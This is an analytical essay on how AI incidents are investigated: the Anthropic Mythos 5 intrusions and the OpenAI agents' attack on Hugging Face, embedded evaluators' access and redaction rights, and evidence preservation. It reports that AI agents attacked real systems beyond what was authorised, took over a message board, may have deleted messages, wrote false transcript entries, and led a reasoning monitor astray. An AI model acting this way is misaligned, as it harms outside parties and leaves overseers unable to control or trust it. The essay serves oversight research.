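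By September, Anthropic had run experiments on the models, restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous.

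Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

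The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target, and it attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

Few outsiders could have run these experiments. METR never got access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could not test OpenAI's explanation in the same way. Anthropic had the models, used them to check its own account, and published results that made Claude look worse. It also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can dispute its interpretation of at least one incident.

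But for six weeks the public had only an explanation that Anthropic later rejected, and nobody outside the company could have rejected it sooner. Several of the more reassuring conclusions in the September account also rest on Anthropic's work alone. For example, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and could not trace it to a single cause in training.

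### The search for more incidents

For its July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it. Having to collect its files for METR therefore improved Anthropic's investigation before METR reported anything.

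Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of the search. A method that missed one serious incident in five would still catch all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 4). Claude was also reviewing models from its own family. When Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read models' reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Similar reasoning could have misled Claude in other transcripts, although it flagged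 this one.

The September account did not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it also planned to assess transcripts from those tests.

### METR's agreement to investigate

Anthropic announced in the same post that METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms would make a warning sign from a month earlier easier to find than in METR's six days of work on the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had fixed the dates.

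The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it if both agree. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but the company could still refuse an extension. Anthropic did not say in its summary of the terms who could redact the report.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Its *Updates* listed no report on these incidents in late November, and its home page featured none on 5 December. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November, but METR may have started later or received an extension.

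### From a veto to a right to redact

METR's other work at Anthropic assessed general risks, not particular incidents. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed, relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the facts behind it are correct. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and expected future work to have different terms, because they had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced a new policy.

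Even a review of this kind can change a developer's claims. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then wrote an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between them. Readers of its report on the Hugging Face attack had no such comparison.

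METR staff have since begun to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto what they publish, a change that Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

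Anthropic has a security reason to keep custody of the evidence and have this work done on its own machines. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. A bank supervisor reports alarming findings to an agency that the bank can't dismiss. METR can publish its concerns, but it can't order Anthropic to act on them or insist on staying.

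Amodei had also said that embedded evaluators would report incidents. Embedding evaluators could be more useful than inviting a team after an attack, because people who already know a company's systems would need less time to find the relevant transcripts. However, in its October announcement, Anthropic promised only that METR would publish its risk assessments. It is unclear whether the embedded team could open an incident investigation without the company's agreement.

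### What Anthropic redacted

Three weeks after that announcement, METR published a report that showed how much a developer can remove without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

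METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. National news outlets reported the main finding, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

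Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the confidential details might help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals, and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

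METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did so at the top of its report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This warning was much more useful than none, but readers still could not examine the missing evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers might have interpreted it differently, but they have to accept METR's judgment on these ambiguous points, where judgment mattered most.

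METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

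In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, so the company did not use its redaction right to remove every unwelcome conclusion.

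Similar redactions could do more damage in an incident report. Suppose METR found that one stage of training had made Mythos 5 reckless, and Anthropic removed the description of that stage because competitors could copy it. The public would learn that training caused the recklessness but could not check the finding, and other developers could not tell whether they were training their own models in the same way.

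### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising employee-level access too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the programme met its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord.

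The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit before the company fixes it. It would be harder to justify if the report criticised a model OpenAI was about to release, because customers would start using the model before they could read the criticism.

Apollo Research has the longest assignment with published dates. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may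 explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule might have helped in the Toyota case, where NASA accepted an emailed statement about error correction that Barr later disputed. A formal attestation would make the company answerable for such a statement. But the rule also lets OpenAI block an employee's account that contradicts its own. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest, though readers might not learn what the employee said.

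Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, with six weeks of access starting in early December. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve these staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is part of the organisation being assessed, but it will receive the unredacted report and can compare it with the redacted version.

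Transluce's terms will give it access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but do not allow it to publish results about such models. That restriction would be a serious problem in an incident investigation. Under it, METR would have had to leave most of the Hugging Face attack out of its public report, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

METR's assignment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI also intends to have METR test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

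None of the four agreements covers investigating a particular incident. Apollo might discover an incident when it checks whether models attempted subversion during internal use, and METR might find one in the training records. But neither organisation has announced a right to extend its work into a full investigation.

| Work | Subject | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's four intrusions | Incidents | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary |
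| METR's October review for Anthropic | One section of a risk report | Veto and redaction |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Redaction, no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Redaction, requests for delay, attestation of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests | Redaction, requests for delay, no results on internal-only models |
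| METR at OpenAI | One training run, probably also monitoring | Redaction, requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Redaction, requests for delay |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but thought it had chosen credible partners for valuable work it had allowed voluntarily.

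### Assessors' remaining ties to developers

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but it uses free computing credits from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs.

METR could probably afford to pay for most of its credits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it valued its free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000, about 0.6 per cent of that sum. Paying would remove one easy criticism, but METR would still depend on developers for access, because no outsider can buy an unreleased model's transcripts without the developer's consent.

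METR also limits who can fund it. According to its Every.org fundraising page, *METR*, it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so Anthropic's staff can't fund an organization that assesses Anthropic. The wording doesn't exclude investors who own shares in a developer but don't work there, even though they too could lose money if METR's findings were harsh.

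Personal ties are harder to limit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors, who can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers still can't tell whether someone softened criticism of a friend.

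People also move between developers and assessors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, previously worked at OpenAI. Such experience helps an investigator know which records to request. But an assessor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait a set time before moving between a developer and an assessor.

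Organisations can have similar ties. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on several studies, including tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming against their developers. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that a developer may want to buy has an unusually large sum at stake in the relationship.

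Stricter rules on conflicts would exclude some of the few organisations able to do this work. METR's work includes the embedded team at Anthropic, the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents and at least one assessment at OpenAI. METR also depends on developers for most of its reports on models' capabilities. It produced 12 of the 15 reports it lists in partnership with the companies concerned, and the three without company involvement all covered Chinese models.

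With so few assessors, the same organisation may also have to investigate a problem that it missed earlier. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR could not have reviewed an incident it had not been told about, but investigators should still ask whether it ought to have requested records that would have revealed the intrusion. If METR ran that investigation, it would be judging its own work. Transluce, which also investigates incidents, could examine the question instead.

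## Securing and checking evidence that only the developer holds

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on records that the developer makes and stores. Better contract terms can't recover a transcript the developer has deleted. Forensic engineers have long faced a similar problem, because one side in a dispute usually has the broken part, and they have developed rules for such cases.

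### Rules for physical evidence

Suppose a house burns down, investigators suspect a gas valve, and the homeowner's insurer takes the valve away. The insurer and the valve's maker both need to be sure that the valve in the laboratory is the one from the house, in the same condition, before they can argue about whether it cracked before or during the fire. The insurer keeps a chain of custody for this purpose, which is a record of who had the valve, when and where they had it, and what they did to it. ASTM E1188, a voluntary standard for technical investigators, covers collecting and labelling evidence and keeping such records.

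A metallurgist may have to cut the valve open to see how the crack grew, and nobody can examine it uncut after that. Under another standard, ASTM E860, an engineer who plans a test that could alter the evidence should warn the client and recommend notifying the other interested parties, so that they can object or attend. This often leads to a joint examination, in which experts for each side agree on a written procedure, photograph and X-ray the valve, and watch while one of them cuts it. All the experts then have the same evidence to work from, though they may still disagree about the crack.

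Voluntary standards don't bind engineers, but a judge can punish a party for spoliation, which means losing, altering or destroying evidence it should have kept. A common penalty is to let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Several US federal appeals courts have allowed this assumption even when the party was only careless. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal Judicature, a change to the federal rules that year ended this for electronic data but did not change the law on physical objects. In those courts, a company could therefore face this penalty for carelessly throwing away a valve but not for carelessly deleting the valve's test data.

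The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) summarises the conditions for applying the amended Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge must find that the party should have kept the data because it anticipated a lawsuit, that it did not take reasonable steps to do so, and that the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or end the case, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

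Judges sometimes end a case because a party failed to preserve evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a trade secrets dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide had left on a setting that deleted emails after 90 days, and its staff had moved to an app with disappearing messages. The judge imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party without a trial.

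Rule 37(e) does not itself require anyone to keep evidence. That duty comes from older case law and starts when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A developer that deletes an agent's logs after 30 days and first hears of any harm on day 45 has probably not broken any rule.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which controls the car's speed and steering while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

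After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer sends the company a "snapshot", a package of data that includes what the cameras detected. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video showing what the software recognised and what path it planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

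About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some files from one computer and told the investigator that they were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the other, the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the victims' side, explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have destroyed the snapshot. If Tesla had treated the computer like the cracked valve, it would have notified the other interested parties first.

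Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued it in 2022, and they began asking for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found camera footage and some logs but no snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

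In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' hacker, known as greentheonly, who takes Tesla computers apart as a hobby, told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would have given the same advice if he had wanted to destroy the evidence. The two sides negotiated terms and inspected the computers together that October. Greentheonly then worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the storage that included files marked for deletion, so a mistake could not damage the original. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

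The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She refused in April 2025, finding too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". The plaintiffs had some grounds for suspicion, since a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. But an employee can have a harmless reason for deleting a file, such as freeing storage.

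Bloom used Rule 37(b), which covers disobeyed court orders, rather than Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic data, because the data had survived. She pointed out that the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial, so the delay had not damaged their case. By recovering the snapshot, the plaintiffs had reduced the harm for which she could punish Tesla. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, the plaintiffs would have had little reason to doubt Tesla's statement that the snapshot had never arrived.

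The video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles per hour. Both sides had the same data but still disagreed about who was to blame. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver could have reacted, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

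On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue" in its request for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly.

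Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

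In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman drew on the case to advise anyone investigating a serious Tesla crash to keep people away from the car's computer and secure a chain of custody over the memory card inside it, as a backup "in case Tesla mysteriously loses your data". However, greentheonly said Tesla had since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, so this backup may not keep working.

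### No wreck to examine

The plaintiffs succeeded because the car had made a second copy and the police had stored it. An AI agent that runs on the developer's servers leaves no computer for the police to store, and the victim's own records do not include the agent's instructions or reasoning. If the developer says it searched its archive and found nothing, nobody else has a copy to check that claim against.

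Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. Calculations in the memory of the chips that run the model can disappear before a request ends. The full text given to the model, including any documents fetched for it, disappears when the request ends unless someone logged it. Logs last as long as the company keeps them. The model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data last longest. They are often the best evidence of why the model misbehaved, but usually only the developer has them.

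The paper sorts investigators by their level of access. "White-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. "Grey-box" access includes the logs, the prompts and the records of the agent's actions, but not the weights or the training data. "Black-box" access includes only the system's inputs and outputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent an example in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data and can be highly confident of this. The adviser's firm finds a suspect document in the assistant's database, but the document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, so the firm can only partly explain what happened. A regulator sees the harmful pattern from outside and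 cannot tell which of the possible causes produced it. The regulator also discovers that the developer has already updated the model, so it may be testing a different system from the one that caused the harm.

The example is made up, so it illustrates the argument without proving it. But the difficulty is real, because the company best able to find the cause may also have to pay for the incident.

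METR's access in the Hugging Face investigation was closest to grey-box, while Anthropic had white-box access when it reran its own models to test competing explanations.

### What each record can prove

An investigator needs several kinds of record, because each leaves a different question open:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What the agent read and did, and the reasons it wrote down | Whether those reasons were the real ones, and whether the agent falsified entries |
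| System logs | When actions took place, which filters ran and what left the network | Why the agent acted |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the model under test is the one that did the harm | How that model behaves, until someone runs it |
| Software around the model | Whether the agent received faulty information or a filter failed | Why the model responded as it did |
| Training records | Whether examples or rewards encouraged the behaviour | Whether they caused it in this case |
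| Ability to rerun the model | How often the behaviour recurs, and which changes stop it | What happened in the original run |

The software around a model, often called scaffolding, assembles its prompts and passes information between the model and its tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. An investigator who compared the full error log with the text the model received could see that the agent had not ignored the missing messages.

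Training records matter because even a developer may not foresee the effect of its changes. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Without a list of those changes, an outsider could not have proposed this explanation. Some methods trace behaviour to particular training examples, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that for large models the results are often approximate and hard to reproduce.

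An investigator who reruns the model needs its settings too, including the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. Without the seed, the model can act differently each time. Even with it, a website the agent visited may have changed, so one rerun proves little. If the agent attacks in 40 of 50 reruns, but in only 5 of 50 after the investigator removes one sentence from its instructions, that sentence probably contributed to the attacks.

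Missing details can create a lot of work for an investigator. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it was not feasible to reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. When METR tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could put two events in the wrong order and make an effect look like the cause.

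Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete records of every component's inputs and outputs, with times and version numbers, for a default period that they can extend if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as handling users' money. They also want developers to keep details of the tools an agent used, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent acted. Because these records can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues weigh their value against privacy and storage costs. They accept that an incident might be impossible to investigate fully if the customer has a no-storage agreement.

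### Tracing 100 messages

METR also had to find out whether OpenAI had given it the transcripts of all the agents involved. It drew 100 random text messages from its copy of the agents' message board and had an AI agent search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified an agent that wrote or probably wrote the message, but not the action itself, and for one it found no source. The detailed breakdown in METR's appendix adds up to 101, so one of its categories is probably one too high. Some transcripts had stopped too early, and others had gaps because a reset of the agent's workspace had wiped its recent history. After one reset, an agent remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

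A different sample of 100 would have given a slightly different result. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the standard way to allow for this. It excludes any true share so low that a sample would contain 93 or more successes less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and any so high that a sample would contain 93 or fewer less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval runs from about 86 to 97 per cent, and METR's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity is well within that range.

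If the six partial matches also count, the result is 99 out of 100 and the interval runs from about 94.6 to almost 100 per cent. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That conclusion is most likely correct, but the sample alone does not rule out a figure just below 95 per cent.

Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, the result would have supported only the claim that the transcripts covered at least about 97 per cent of all messages. At 97 per cent coverage, METR would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of tracing all 100 (0.97 to the power of 100). METR counted about 63,000 text messages on the board, so a 3 per cent gap would be about 1,900 messages.

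Larger samples give more precise estimates. On its second visit, METR identified 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack in a random sample and could trace only three to its transcripts. That is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25 per cent, which narrows the range to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. OpenAI's test was more precise, but it was carried out by the company under investigation.

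A sample of messages also over-represents agents that wrote a lot. An agent that posted five of the 63,000 messages would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in METR's sample, and an agent that only read the board could not have appeared.

More seriously, OpenAI supplied the copy of the board from which METR drew its sample. METR could have traced every message in that copy and still missed thousands that were not in it.

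Messages could have gone missing without any dishonesty by OpenAI. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control over the system that hosted the board, which probably made deleting messages fairly easy, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. METR thought significant deletion unlikely because the attempts it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. The copy held about 20 million entries, and METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. An OpenAI researcher helped it examine the rest, which did not look like deliberate messages.

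A better test would start from a list that OpenAI did not control. An investigator could pick 100 hostile requests at random from Hugging Face's server logs and try to trace each to a transcript. If 30 had no match, either transcripts were missing or someone else took part in the attack. This test would cover only actions that reached Hugging Face, so it would miss agents that planned the attack without carrying out any of it.

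### Orders, neutral copies and fingerprints

A court can order a company to keep records that it would normally delete. In May 2025, in copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times and others, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. The requirement to keep new logs ended that autumn. OpenAI had objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but an order limited to a few named test runs would raise far fewer privacy problems.

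A preservation order can't recover what the company has already deleted, and getting one usually requires a lawsuit. It also has to be precise, because an order to keep "transcripts" might let a developer delete the scaffolding or retire the only copy of the model. At a March 2024 hearing in the Tesla case, a magistrate judge told the company to produce any existing augmented video of the crash. The two sides could not agree on how to put his instruction in writing, and Tesla later argued that there had been no formal order for it to disobey. Laws that require AI companies to keep logs, by contrast, can apply before any dispute begins.

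The developer could deposit a copy of the records of each large test with a neutral organisation that opens them only if both sides agree or a court orders it, an arrangement known as escrow. The developer could then no longer lose or alter the only copy. But the neutral organisation would have only what the developer had sent, and a collection of private chats and unreleased models would attract thieves. The developer could encrypt a model's weights and give the key to a second organisation, so that neither organisation could run the model alone. Rerunning the model would still take a great deal of computing power and probably the developer's own software.

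Cryptographic fingerprints are much cheaper. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The code does not reveal what the file contains, so a developer could send an outsider the fingerprint of every transcript on the day of the run. If the developer handed over a transcript a year later, an investigator could recalculate its code and compare it with the original. A match would show that the file had not changed since the developer sent the fingerprint.

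Fingerprints can also expose missing transcripts. If the developer had deposited 10,000 fingerprints and later produced 9,950 transcripts, the investigator could ask for the other 50. This works only for runs that the developer fingerprinted. To detect any others, the investigator would need an outside record, such as computing bills.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want something similar for models, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular action to the exact model version, settings and documents behind it. Without one, an outsider who tests a model after an incident has to trust the developer's claim that it is the same model. They describe this as a capability the field still has to develop.

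A fingerprint cannot show that a file was true when it was made. If OpenAI had fingerprinted each transcript as soon as its run ended, the 96 in which METR found false entries would still have matched their fingerprints a month later. To catch such entries, an investigator needs a second record of the same action that the agent could not reach, such as a log of the commands that actually ran, kept on a separate machine.

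## Laws and proposals on who appoints the investigator

Few laws specify which records an AI developer must keep, and fewer let anyone other than the developer choose who investigates an incident. The European Union's AI Act grants the broadest powers. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore choose the investigator, but the Act provides for these tests to check whether a model complies with the Act or is dangerous, not to reconstruct a particular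 incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a more detailed voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. They investigate the cause themselves and include their analysis in their reports. They must keep records of the incident for at least five years, but the Code does not require them to store every transcript in case an incident comes to light later.

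The Act has stricter rules on evidence for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Makers of these systems must build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for the incident's cause before telling the authorities, much as an engineer should warn the other parties before cutting open a valve. These duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that many AI agents may not count as high-risk, and that the Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which could slow a response.

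The EU's rules apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, which came from an unreleased model.

### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

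Under SB 53's definition, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

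SB 53 neither requires developers to keep transcripts nor assigns anyone to investigate. It gives the emergency office no right to inspect a developer's files, though the state's attorney general can investigate suspected violations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

These gaps are common. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam for what they require when someone has to halt an AI system. None fully specifies what evidence the developer must preserve. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to that evidence.

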